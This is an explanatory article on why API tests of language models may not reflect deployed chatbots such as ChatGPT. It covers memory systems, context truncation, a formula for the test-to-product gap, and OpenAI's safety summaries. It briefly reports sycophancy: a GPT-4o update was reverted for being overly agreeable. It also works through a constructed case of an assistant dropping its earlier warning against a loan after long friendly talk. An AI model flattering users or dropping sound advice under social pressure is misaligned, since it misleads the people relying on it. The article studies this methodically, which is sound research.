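# API testing and the undisclosed memory features of deployed AI assistants

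## What a deployed assistant adds to the model that researchers test

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are consumer products built around large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text. Researchers who study how such a model behaves, such as how accurate it is or how readily it flatters people, mostly question it through an API, the programming interface that lets software send text to a model and receive its answer. The public uses the website or app, which this literature calls the interface. In the interface, the developer's software puts standing instructions, facts about the user and passages from earlier chats in front of each message before the model receives it. API tests examine the model without those additions. How well their results apply to the product depends on what the additions are, and developers disclose little about them and change them often.

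When someone asks a model "What should I have for lunch?" through the API, the model receives only those six words, and a sensible answer will be generic. OpenAI's help article *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* uses the same question to explain that a user who once told ChatGPT they like Thai food may get an answer that takes this into account. The model can be identical in both cases, but it receives different text, which can change its answers considerably. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), Tesla came up 35% of the time when people asked their own chatbot accounts to recommend companies, compared with 93% in API calls.

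### A stateless call

Researchers usually test a model with a harness, software that sends the test prompts as requests, manages the conversation and scores the answers. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation, meaning that the model keeps nothing from the previous request. For a second turn of conversation, the harness has to send the first message, the model's first answer and the new message together. Every later turn also resends the whole conversation, so a 20-turn conversation takes 20 requests, each longer than the last.

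The tester resends the conversation with each API request, so the test harness can delete a turn between requests or add words the model never produced. OpenAI also offers stored conversations, which remove the need to resend, but the tester still decides whether to use them and knows which messages went in.

The assembled context is everything the model receives before it answers. In a plain API test, it is more or less what the tester wrote. The context window limits its size, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI defines the window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, including the answer and any reasoning the model generates before it.

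Context windows are much larger in the API than they have been in the product. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 tokens for each of its two newest models. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* listed 16,000 tokens for the everyday "Instant" model on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and Business, and 128,000 on Pro and Enterprise. Paying users who manually selected the slower "Thinking" model got at least 256,000. The comparison is inexact because the API figure is for later models. Still, a test harness that resends a whole conversation to a million-token window will almost never have to leave anything out, while a product with a 32,000-token window will have to once the conversation exceeds that limit.

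### The path of a message through a product

When a user sends the lunch question through the app, it passes through several stages before the model receives it. The order below is schematic because products differ.

The developer's instructions come first, in a text called the system prompt. It sets the tone and describes the tools the model may use, such as web search. Users usually don't see the system prompt, but they can add custom instructions, such as "keep answers short".

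The product also adds saved memories, which are separate facts about the user that it stores and shows to the model in later chats. If the user once told ChatGPT to remember that she is vegetarian, it can include that fact with her question about lunch.

Chat-history memory is looser. The product derives it from past chats, and nobody has to ask for it. The Thai food belongs here. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this information, unlike an explicit saved memory, can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. So the question might arrive with the Thai food attached in March and without it in May, though the user has touched no setting. (ChatGPT has had saved memories since April 2024 and has drawn on past chats more widely since April 2025, by OpenAI's own account.)

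A product may also use retrieval, which selects stored passages that seem relevant to the new message, such as last week's exchange about a noodle bar near the office, and adds them to the context. On some plans, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and a connected Gmail account. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context is likely to improve the answer. Whether a search takes place can therefore differ between two users, or between two wordings of the same question.

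All of this has to fit into the context window along with the current conversation and the answer. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Pricing*, system instructions, memories and internal processing share the space with the user's input, and the room left for input "may change dynamically" with the features in use and the content of memory. A user with a lot of stored memory can therefore run out of room earlier in a long chat than a user with none. The total size of the window is also hard to determine from outside. In June 2026, the pricing page listed 27,000 tokens for the Instant model on the free plan, while the help article listed 16,000.

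When a conversation grows too long for the context window, it has to be shortened. Truncation drops part of it, usually the oldest part. Summarization replaces earlier messages with a shorter text that a model writes. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* describes summarization near the limit for paying users who have code execution turned on. OpenAI's pricing page and its GPT-5.5 help article give the sizes of ChatGPT's context windows but no rule for handling conversations that exceed them.

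The model answers only after this. The software may then filter the text, and it formats the answer for the screen. ChatGPT may list "Sources" below a response, such as a past chat or a saved memory, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

A test harness can imitate nearly all of these stages. Google's *Manage application history*, a guide for programmers who build on a stateless API, lets the programmer decide how many recent turns to keep, how long the summary should be and which older material to use. A tester can write a system prompt, invent a user profile and attach a search over old chats, but doesn't know how the developer built the product's versions of these. An API test with an invented profile tests the model's response to that profile, and somebody still has to show that the profile resembles what the product would have supplied.

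Outside testers cannot reproduce every stage between prompt and answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into nine layers and records what an outside tester can do about each. The researchers could send identical text, turn off visible memory features and strip the formatting from the answers. They could vary the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of words is, and try system prompts that circulate publicly, though those copies may be incomplete or out of date. They could hold the subscription plan fixed, but they could not rule out that the developer was routing some accounts to an experimental variant. They could not see the servers' inner workings or the exact model weights behind a given answer.

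Some API features are opaque as well. OpenAI offers programmers automatic summarization, which it calls "compaction". The programmer sets the length at which it starts, but OpenAI returns the result in encrypted form and describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". To find out whether a given fact survived, a tester has to question the model and infer from its answers. Anthropic's version, described in *Compaction*, returns a block that contains the summary, so the tester can check it directly.

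### A constructed example: 200 turns in a 32,000-token budget

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the token budget, which matches the context window that OpenAI listed for Plus users of the Instant model in June 2026. A man has been talking to an assistant for 200 turns. Each turn, made up of one message and its reply, is 300 tokens long, so the conversation totals 60,000 tokens. In turn 12, he said he had lent half his savings to his brother-in-law's restaurant, and the assistant firmly advised him not to lend more. Now he asks whether to lend another 5,000.

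Suppose the product sets aside 32,000 tokens for the conversation so far. This is generous, since in practice instructions, memories and the answer would take up part of the same window. At 300 tokens each, 106 turns fit. If the product keeps only the most recent ones, the model receives turns 95 to 200. Once the conversation passed turn 117, turn 12 no longer fit, and it can now reach the model only through a summary or retrieval.

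| Policy | What the model receives with the new question | The advice from turn 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history (a harness with a large window) | All 200 turns, 60,000 tokens | There, word for word |
| Truncation | Turns 95–200, 31,800 tokens | Gone |
| Summarization | A 2,000-token summary of turns 1–100, then turns 101–200 | There only if the summary includes it |
| Retrieval | Five older turns that the search selects, then turns 100–200 | There only if the search selects turn 12 |

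The summary in the third row reduces 30,000 tokens to 2,000. It might well keep "has put money into a relative's restaurant" but lose the warning. As the chat grows, the product will also have to summarize its own summaries, and each round could drop the warning. Retrieval depends on wording. "Should I lend him another 5,000?" has a fair chance of matching turn 12 because both are about lending, but "Is it all right to help family out?" is less likely to match.

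The plan matters as much as the policy. On a plan with a 16,000-token limit, the product could keep only the last 53 turns, while a 128,000-token limit would fit the whole conversation. Two people on different plans could have the same conversation with the same model, and only one would get an answer that takes the earlier advice into account.

This matters for research on whether an assistant keeps a stable character over a long conversation, holding to the same standards and continuing to disagree when it has reason to. Suppose the assistant now tells the man to go ahead with the loan. If the model received the full history, it had its own earlier warning available and changed its advice anyway, perhaps after 188 turns of friendly talk. That is a change of character in the ordinary sense. If the history was truncated, the model never received the warning or the fact about the savings,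 and it answered much as it would have answered a stranger. The reply may be identical in both cases, but the remedies differ, because more training against flattery doesn't help a model that is missing the relevant part of the conversation.

The product may also look steadier than the model does in an API test that resends the full history, for example when a user spends the first 80 turns wearing down the assistant's objections and truncation then removes those turns. So a full-history test is neither a worst case nor a best case for the product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrieval, memory and conversation context degraded or destabilized performance, but they add that studies of single components do not establish the size or even the direction of the combined effect. They ran their own measurements with standard test questions in fresh chats, and they acknowledge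 that longer and more conversational inputs may interact differently with a product's components.

### The gap as a formula

The difference between test and product can be written down. Let $b(c, m)$ be the average score for some behaviour when model version $m$ receives assembled context $c$, with the test question included in $c$. The average runs over repeated answers, because a model can answer the same text differently each time. The harness uses one context $c_0$ and one version $m_0$. On date $t$ the product's users bring many different contexts, whose distribution is $C_t$, and the product runs version $m_t$. Then

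$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_t}\left[b(c, m_t)\right] - b(c_0, m_0).$$

In words, the gap is the average behaviour over users' assembled contexts on a given date, minus the behaviour in the harness's context. If the harness test took place on an earlier date $s$, the gap splits exactly into three parts:

- **Context:** $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_s}[b(c, m_0)] - b(c_0, m_0)$, the effect of giving the tested version the users' contexts in place of the harness's.
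- **Model version:** $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_s}[b(c, m_s)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_s}[b(c, m_0)]$, the effect of swapping the tested version for the one the product was running that day. Settings such as the reasoning budget belong here too.
- **Date:** $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_t}[b(c, m_t)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_s}[b(c, m_s)]$, whatever changed in the product between the test and the day one wants to know about.

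The context part covers memory, the system prompt and any truncation. The version part is needed because the name on the screen does not determine which model answers. In June 2026, ChatGPT's Instant setting could automatically switch a hard question to the Thinking model, and Plus users who reached their message limit got a smaller model until the limit reset. Strictly, $m_t$ is therefore a mixture of models. Wang, Baumann and colleagues matched each product to the closest model name in the API, and they treat the remaining uncertainty as a central limitation of their study.

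OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and told users that old chats would continue on newer models, so "outputs may differ". The later edition of the help article, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, covers a new family of models and no longer includes the list of context windows.

In a made-up example, the model advises against the loan in 90% of harness runs. For the same version, the rate falls to 78% with the users' real contexts. The product's version has a rate of 74% with those same contexts. Three months later, after an update, the product's rate is 80%. The gap of minus 10 points is the sum of minus 12 for context, minus 4 for version and plus 6 for date. The total alone would understate the effect of context, because the later update offset part of it.

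An outsider can't get all of these numbers. The 90% comes from the harness, and an outsider can estimate the 74% and the 80% by having enough real users put the question to their own accounts on both dates. That isolates the part due to the date and leaves 16 points for context and version together. Dividing those points between the two requires the 78%. Measuring that takes the text that users' accounts supplied to the model, which only the developer has, and a way to run that text on the version from the test.

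## What OpenAI has published about ChatGPT's memory, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory features in announcements, help articles and a dated changelog, but it does not publish the text that these features supply to the model. The memory began in 2024 as a list of saved facts. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it replaced both with a system it calls Dreaming V3.

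### Saved facts

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced the first design of ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, as a test with a small portion of free and Plus users. A user could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a kindergarten teacher with 25 students prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities, and ChatGPT takes this into account when helping with lesson plans. ChatGPT stored each fact as a separate entry that the user could read and delete in the settings. Deleting the chat in which the fact came up did not delete the entry.

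According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus users outside Europe and Korea got the memory feature in April 2024. Free users got it in September, when ChatGPT also began notifying users whenever it updated a memory.

Saved memories are the easiest of OpenAI's memory designs to study from outside, because a researcher can read the list before a test and check afterwards whether it has changed. Studying them became harder in October 2025, when ChatGPT started ranking saved memories for Plus and Pro users, keeping the most relevant ones "top of mind" and moving others into the background. OpenAI named two of the ranking factors, how recent a detail is and how often the user talks about the topic. The model could therefore receive different facts from two accounts with identical lists if one user had mostly discussed cooking and the other work.

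A model update can also change what ChatGPT saves. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and said it had optimized when the model saves memories. Four days later, OpenAI reverted its most recent GPT-4o update because the answers had become overly agreeable. It is unclear from the release notes whether the reversal included the memory change.

### Dreaming

On April 10, 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, at first for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI described the new material as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats" but did not explain how it gathers them. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT* noted at the time that OpenAI had not clearly explained how the new memory differed from the old one or how the two worked together.

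OpenAI explained this 14 months later in *Dreaming*. With saved memories, ChatGPT writes an entry during the conversation, relying on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." Dreaming is a separate background process that synthesizes many past conversations into what OpenAI calls a memory state, which ChatGPT can use in later chats. The user doesn't have to ask for this. If someone mentions a camera in one chat and its underwater housing in another, the process can combine them into a description of that person's equipment.

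OpenAI illustrates this with a photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping checklist and leaves the user to check compatibility. With memory, it names the user's Sony camera, the housing and two flash models, and recommends a part that fits the setup.

Dreaming also revises old information, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In OpenAI's example of a stale memory, a user back home in California asks for take-out that is still open tonight, and ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore.

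Synthesized memories make repeated tests harder to compare. According to OpenAI's description, a synthesized memory can change between two tests because a date has passed, even if nobody has used the account. It can also draw on several chats, so deleting one of them may not remove the information.

In 2025, dreaming supplemented the saved list, and OpenAI says dreaming was never sufficient as a memory system by itself. The June 2026 version is meant to work without the list, though users can switch back to the list where that option is available. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a coherent prose profile, split into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users see this profile on the memory summary page. OpenAI calls the page a summary of the synthesized memories, so the model may well receive something longer or differently worded.

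OpenAI released these systems to different users at different times. It extended the 2025 version to European subscribers in May of that year, with the feature off by default. In June 2025, free users got what OpenAI called a "lightweight version", which drew on recent conversations and gave short-term continuity. The 2026 system started with Plus and Pro users in the United States, with other countries and the free plan to follow over several weeks. OpenAI credits the expansion to the free plan to a roughly fivefold cut in the computing needed to serve free users. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* took this to mean that free accounts would get dreaming for the first time. If so, OpenAI has not described how the lightweight version worked. In the summer of 2026, two people could be using the same model with quite different memory systems.

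OpenAI labels the 2025 system "Dreaming V0" and the 2026 system "Dreaming V3." Neither that post nor the release notes mention V1 or V2, and OpenAI does not seem to have described them anywhere else. They may have been unreleased prototypes, or they may have run in the product, since the release notes list two improvements to memory between V0 and V3. In January 2026, ChatGPT became more reliable at finding specific details from past chats, and in May it became faster at searching them. OpenAI attaches no version number to either change. A researcher who collected answers from people's accounts in March 2026 can report the date and the name of the model, but not which memory system was running.

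### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI evaluated each system on recalling facts, following preferences and staying current over time. The Decoder reported most of the success rates. The 2025 figure for preferences comes from Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, which describes the tests as internal evaluations.

| Aim | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and Dreaming V0 | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
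|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large gains, although Dreaming V3 still failed about one test in six on facts and more than one in four on preferences.

OpenAI only briefly describes the three sets of prompts behind the scores. The prompts for facts require the model to recall something about the user, as in the photography example. For preferences, a vegetarian user might ask for help with meal prep, and the answer should suggest vegetarian food. In the third set, the right answer changes over time. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used, whether the chat histories came from real users, or who graded the answers. It writes that the model is "rewarded" for using the relevant context correctly. In machine learning, this word usually refers to training. If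 OpenAI also trained the system on examples like these, the scores partly measure performance on a task the system was trained for.

OpenAI also doesn't say which model answered the prompts. The rise from 41.5% to 82.8% is due to memory alone if OpenAI used one model throughout, but partly due to better models if it ran each memory system with that year's model.

Each score also combines several steps. To help the vegetarian user, ChatGPT has to store her preference and supply it to the model when she asks about meals, and the model has to apply it. A failure at any step can cause a bad answer, and an overall success rate can't show which step failed.

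An outsider could repeat the tests in part by mentioning invented facts in ordinary chats on several new accounts, waiting for the background process to run, and then asking questions that depend on those facts. They would have to guess how long to wait, because OpenAI doesn't publish how often the process runs. On accounts that offer both systems, they could compare the new memory with the saved list. They couldn't check OpenAI's percentages without its prompts and grading rules. They may not be able to test the 2025 column at all, because it is unclear whether switching back to the list also restores the first version of dreaming.

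All three aims concern how useful memory is to the user, so OpenAI's scores give no evidence about whether memory makes ChatGPT more flattering, or less accurate on questions unrelated to the user. Those effects matter most for comparing API tests with the product.

### What the Memory FAQ leaves open

The memory summary is the closest a user can get to seeing the synthesized memory. In the current Memory FAQ, OpenAI warns that the summary can leave out minor details, anything "unsuitable for the summary," and information from sources that ChatGPT doesn't list one by one. A fact missing from the summary may therefore still affect an answer. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. A tester can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the model generates that reply too.

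The "Sources" list under a response only partially records what memory contributed, and it is not included when a user shares the conversation through a link. Researchers who collect conversations through shared links therefore don't receive the list unless participants copy it separately.

OpenAI says that another control, "Don't mention this again," reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting the original source. This description leaves unclear whether the model still receives the information. If a user tells ChatGPT not to bring up his divorce, it might stop mentioning the divorce but still let it affect advice about moving house, which a tester who only looks for the word "divorce" would miss.

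ChatGPT's settings don't let a tester vary each part of memory separately. On accounts with separate switches, turning off saved memories also turns off the use of chat history, so a tester can have both, saved memories alone, or neither. To measure the effect of chat history alone, they would have to leave both switches on and keep the saved list empty, which takes some care because ChatGPT can add entries without being asked.

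Switching ChatGPT's memory off and on again does not reset it, because past chats stay in the account and ChatGPT may create new memories from them when the user turns memory back on. When a user turns off chat history, OpenAI schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, so it may not disappear immediately. A new account is a cleaner starting point for a test, but it lacks the history that makes a real user's account worth testing.

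ChatGPT also decides when to use memory, with one exception documented in the release notes. Since April 2026, a feature called "Fast answers" has handled some common factual questions, such as a request for the Seven Wonders of the World, without referring to past chats or memory. Some factual test questions might take this route in the app. If so, a researcher who found that memory had no effect on them would learn little about its effect on answers to personal questions. Users can turn the feature off, and researchers studying memory probably should do so.

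ChatGPT may also use remembered details to write web search queries, so a user's location or diet can change which restaurants the search returns. An API test that adds a user profile to the prompt would not capture this unless it also let the model search.

The memory features an account has depend on its plan, region, platform and workspace settings, and OpenAI tells users that a setting they can't find may not be available to them yet. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, for example, the newer memory is off by default. Even with memory turned off, ChatGPT may still use limited safety-relevant context from earlier chats in rare, high-risk situations.

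### Temporary chats

A temporary chat does not appear in the user's history, and for more than two years OpenAI also presented it as the standard way to have a conversation without memory. OpenAI wrote in February 2024 that temporary chats "won't use memory," and repeated this in its release notes on June 12, 2026.

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI announced in its release notes that users can choose whether a temporary chat is personalized. A personalized chat can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins (connections to other apps and tools), while an unpersonalized one uses none of these. Users make this choice before the first message and can't change it afterward. Neither kind creates new memories while the chat remains temporary.

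OpenAI's pages are not fully consistent about whether temporary chats are personalized by default. The August release note says they are not. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says users can "turn personalization off" before the conversation begins, which suggests that it is on. The Memory FAQ says to select "Unpersonalized" to avoid using existing memories. OpenAI's *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app* still describes a blank slate with no memories, but says ChatGPT will follow any custom instructions. The new unpersonalized option leaves custom instructions out. A temporary chat can therefore now include more or less of the user's information than the macOS page describes.

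It was also hard to tell who had the new menu. Notebookcheck reported that the release notes listed the Plus, Pro and Business plans, but it found the menu on a free account in Germany two days after the announcement. The release notes entry no longer lists any plans.

By OpenAI's account, temporary chats ran without memory in June 2026, so a study of ChatGPT without memory only had to report that it used them. For a test in September, the researcher also needs to record which option was selected, so that others can interpret or repeat the study. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, and if memory is on, ChatGPT may then use the test conversation to personalize later chats on the same account.

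### What is disclosed and what is not

The table compares what OpenAI has published with what a researcher would need in order to reconstruct the model's input.

| Item | Disclosed for ChatGPT | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| What is stored | The kinds of sources, the list of saved memories and a high-level summary | The full synthesized memory |
| What triggers retrieval | ChatGPT looks for past context when it is likely to improve the answer | How ChatGPT judges this, and how much it retrieves |
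| Text given to the model | Some of the sources behind a personalized answer | The wording, order and length of what memory adds |
| Truncation limits within a chat | Context window sizes for several plans and settings | Which messages ChatGPT drops or shortens when the window is full |
| Summarizing model | A background process synthesizes memories | The model, its instructions and how often it runs |
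| Version numbers | V0 for 2025 and V3 for 2026 | V1 and V2, and which version served an account on a given day |
| Record of changes | Dated release notes | A complete history of changes to memory |

OpenAI's February 2026 release notes listed a total context window of 256,000 tokens for a manually selected Thinking model, split into 128,000 for input and up to 128,000 for output. A conversation of 200,000 tokens would therefore exceed the input limit despite being smaller than the total window. ChatGPT also converts pasted text of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment, which OpenAI says helps prevent large pastes from using up the context window. A tester who pastes a long transcript into the app may so be giving the model something different from the same transcript in an API request. The "Show in text field" option turns the attachment back into ordinary text.

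The release notes help date changes, but they are incomplete. They have no entry for the April 2025 launch of chat-history memory, probably the largest change to ChatGPT's memory up to that point, though they list its extension to Europe under May 8. Entries can also come late. On February 4, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that on January 10 it had shortened the time its Thinking model spent reasoning on two settings and, unintentionally, on a third. This change affected reasoning rather than memory, but anyone comparing answers from December and late January would have had no notice of it at the time.

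Because OpenAI rolls out memory changes gradually, a release date doesn't show when a particular account changed. OpenAI says users receive a notice in the product when the new memory becomes available to them. A study that recruits real users could ask whether they have seen this notice and which memory controls appear in their settings. Their answers would separate people with the saved list from people with synthesized memory, but wouldn't identify the version within either group.

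Anthropic states in its documentation that it summarizes long Claude chats for some paying users, a policy that OpenAI's documentation lacks for ChatGPT. Anthropic's API returns readable summaries, but these don't show what a summary in the app has kept. Google's guide to conversation history covers applications that programmers build themselves, so it can't be used to fill in the table for the Gemini app.

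## ChatGPT's safety summaries, which work even when memory is off

ChatGPT can still use some information from earlier chats when memory is off. On May 14, 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A tester can't see these notes, and OpenAI's documentation describes no setting that turns them off.

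### How the notes work

Some requests are alarming only in light of an earlier conversation. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague. On Thursday, he opens a new chat and asks how to find out where someone works now. The question is ordinary by itself, and a model that receives only Thursday's chat would probably answer it.

OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write a note about the relevant part of the earlier chat. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond carefully to these notes, for example by calming the situation, refusing to give certain details or suggesting something safer. On Thursday, ChatGPT might therefore encourage the man to talk to someone and decline to help him find the colleague.

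Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation may be relevant and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI hasn't published the resulting rules. It doesn't say whether a note lasts for days or months, and describes no way for users to read or correct one.

According to OpenAI's memory FAQ, the memory switch does not control limited, safety-related uses of context. This exception also applies to temporary chats, including unpersonalized ones, and OpenAI's help page on temporary chats refers readers to the May post for details. It is less clear whether a temporary chat can itself lead to a safety summary. Temporary chats don't create memories, but OpenAI distinguishes safety summaries from long-term memory, and it can store temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety reasons.

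### The case for keeping the notes narrow

OpenAI wants to connect warning signs without overreacting in ordinary conversations, which vastly outnumber the dangerous ones. This is a good reason to keep the notes' scope narrow, because false alarms are hard to avoid when real cases are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are at serious risk, and the note-writing model detects 90% of them but also writes a mistaken note about 1% of everyone else. It would produce 900 correct notes and 9,990 mistaken ones. If ChatGPT uses the notes only for serious safety concerns, most of the mistaken ones should have little effect.

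Keeping these notes for only a limited time also makes sense. They concern some of the most sensitive things people tell ChatGPT, and someone who had a terrible week in March shouldn't still get guarded answers in December.

There is also a reasonable argument, which OpenAI doesn't make in the post, for keeping the summaries on when memory is off. Someone planning violence could otherwise disable the safeguard by changing a setting, and publishing the exact retention period could tell them how long to wait.

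OpenAI said in May that it might explore similar methods for biology or cybersecurity. It does not appear to have announced such an extension since.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI tested the updates on challenging conversations that imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
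|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The post doesn't give the rates before or after the updates, so the absolute changes are unknown. If the percentages are relative increases, a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. The starting rate would have been at most about 66%, since a 52% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. The model would therefore have failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the cross-conversation tests on harm to others before the updates. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rate was at most 48%. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these limits don't indicate how often ChatGPT failed in everyday use.

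OpenAI has given absolute rates for other tests. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI said that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The relative increase is only about 15%, but the failure rate fell from 14% to about 1%. The 16% improvement in the table could reflect a similar drop in failures, or a rise in the success rate from 50% to 58%.

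It is also unclear how much of the cross-conversation improvement came from the notes. OpenAI credits the updates as a whole, which included new training. Within a single conversation, the earlier messages are normally still in the model's context, so better training probably explains most of the gain there. Across conversations, the notes give the model information it might otherwise lack, but training may also have made it better at using that information. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to test the model with and without notes, both before and after the training.

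The published cross-conversation figures are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May. OpenAI says it tested multiple models to help the improvements last as models changed, but it doesn't give separate results for the others. In August, it announced that newer models would replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT.

OpenAI also evaluated the notes themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower factuality score matters because users can't correct notes they can't see. An average of 4.34 might reflect small inaccuracies in many notes or serious errors in a few. If the scale starts at 1, about one note in six could have received the lowest score and the rest a 5. OpenAI doesn't say who or what graded the notes.

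OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without safety summaries in everyday chats. This is some evidence against a general loss of quality. It is weaker evidence about users whose earlier chats only looked dangerous, such as a novelist whose murder plot a summary recorded as a real plan. Measuring overreaction would require a separate test on such users, and OpenAI reports none.

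### Whether published safety tests include the notes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, came out nine days before the post on safety summaries. For its tests of disallowed content, OpenAI used the base model "without system-level safeguards." A note that another model writes and the product adds to the context seems to be such a safeguard, so these tests probably left the notes out, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

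The same card also reports mental-health tests in which a simulated user has an extended conversation with the model and adapts to its answers. These can reveal problems that develop over many turns. But OpenAI doesn't mention earlier chats or safety summaries when describing the tests, so the tests appear to cover only problems that arise within a single conversation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August replacements, also reports tests without system-level safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the updated GPT-5.5 Instant on simulated self-harm conversations, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. The company said it would investigate why its offline and online results differed.

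Safety summaries could explain part of the disparity if they were active online and missing offline. A simpler explanation is that the online and offline measurements use different conversations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 describes its offline tests as close to a worst case, typically very long conversations that already contain bad responses from past models. Online measurements instead show how common problems are in actual use, where extreme cases may be too rare for a decline on them to be noticeable.

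Two OpenAI system cards from October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list simulated mental-health conversations and a benchmark called MentalHealthBench among their health evaluations. Neither lists a separate health evaluation for safety summaries.

### What an outside test can miss

An API test that sends only Thursday's question leaves out Monday's threat and any note about it. ChatGPT may therefore be safer than the test suggests, because a note could make it more careful with this man. A note could also make it more guarded when the novelist asks a harmless question.

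A tester could include Monday's conversation in the API request, but the man's own words are probably a stronger cue than a short summary. A made-up summary would be closer to what the product uses, but the tester would have to guess its wording and where to put it in the context, and wouldn't know whether the API model had been trained the same way to use such summaries.

Testing in the app doesn't automatically solve this. A fresh account suits tests of ordinary memory, but it has no earlier chats to write notes from, so the test may leave out this safeguard. If a tester instead runs 50 crisis conversations in a row on one account, notes from the first few might affect the rest, even with memory off. Studies of delusional conversations could have the same problems if the simulated user talks about self-harm or violence.

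The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found a similar difference between new and established accounts in another safeguard, ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered them. The institute took this to suggest that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager says.

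The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that most of the testing may have taken place before parental controls had finished activating. Either account history or the timing of activation could explain the pattern, since an older account has had more time both to build up a history and to activate the controls. A tester who saw no effect from safety summaries on new accounts would also struggle to tell whether the feature had failed or wasn't yet active.

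### A paired test across two conversations

A paired test could look for the effect of an earlier chat without seeing the notes. The tester prepares two groups of accounts. Each account in one group has a chat containing signs of danger, while each account in the other has a neutral chat of similar length. The tester turns memory off on all of them, opens a new chat on each and sends the same final message, which is harmless by itself. Raters who don't know which group an answer came from then decide whether it is cautious. The effect of the earlier chat is

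$$\Delta = P(\text{cautious} \mid \text{worrying chat}) - P(\text{cautious} \mid \text{neutral chat}).$$

With ordinary memory off, a clear difference would suggest that ChatGPT used safety-relevant context from the first conversation. To check for overreaction, the tester could repeat the comparison with an unrelated final message, such as a request for a pasta recipe. A third group with memory on would show whether ordinary memory adds to the effect.

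This would take many accounts. If the worrying chat raised the rate of cautious answers from 60% to 80%, the tester would need about 80 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Asking one account 80 times would not be enough, because all the answers would depend on the same history and possibly the same note.

Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that a safety summary caused it, since ChatGPT might have applied some other safety measure to the account. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. ChatGPT may never have created a summary, or the summary may have expired before the second chat. ChatGPT may also have classified the summary as irrelevant, or used it without changing the answer enough for the raters to notice.

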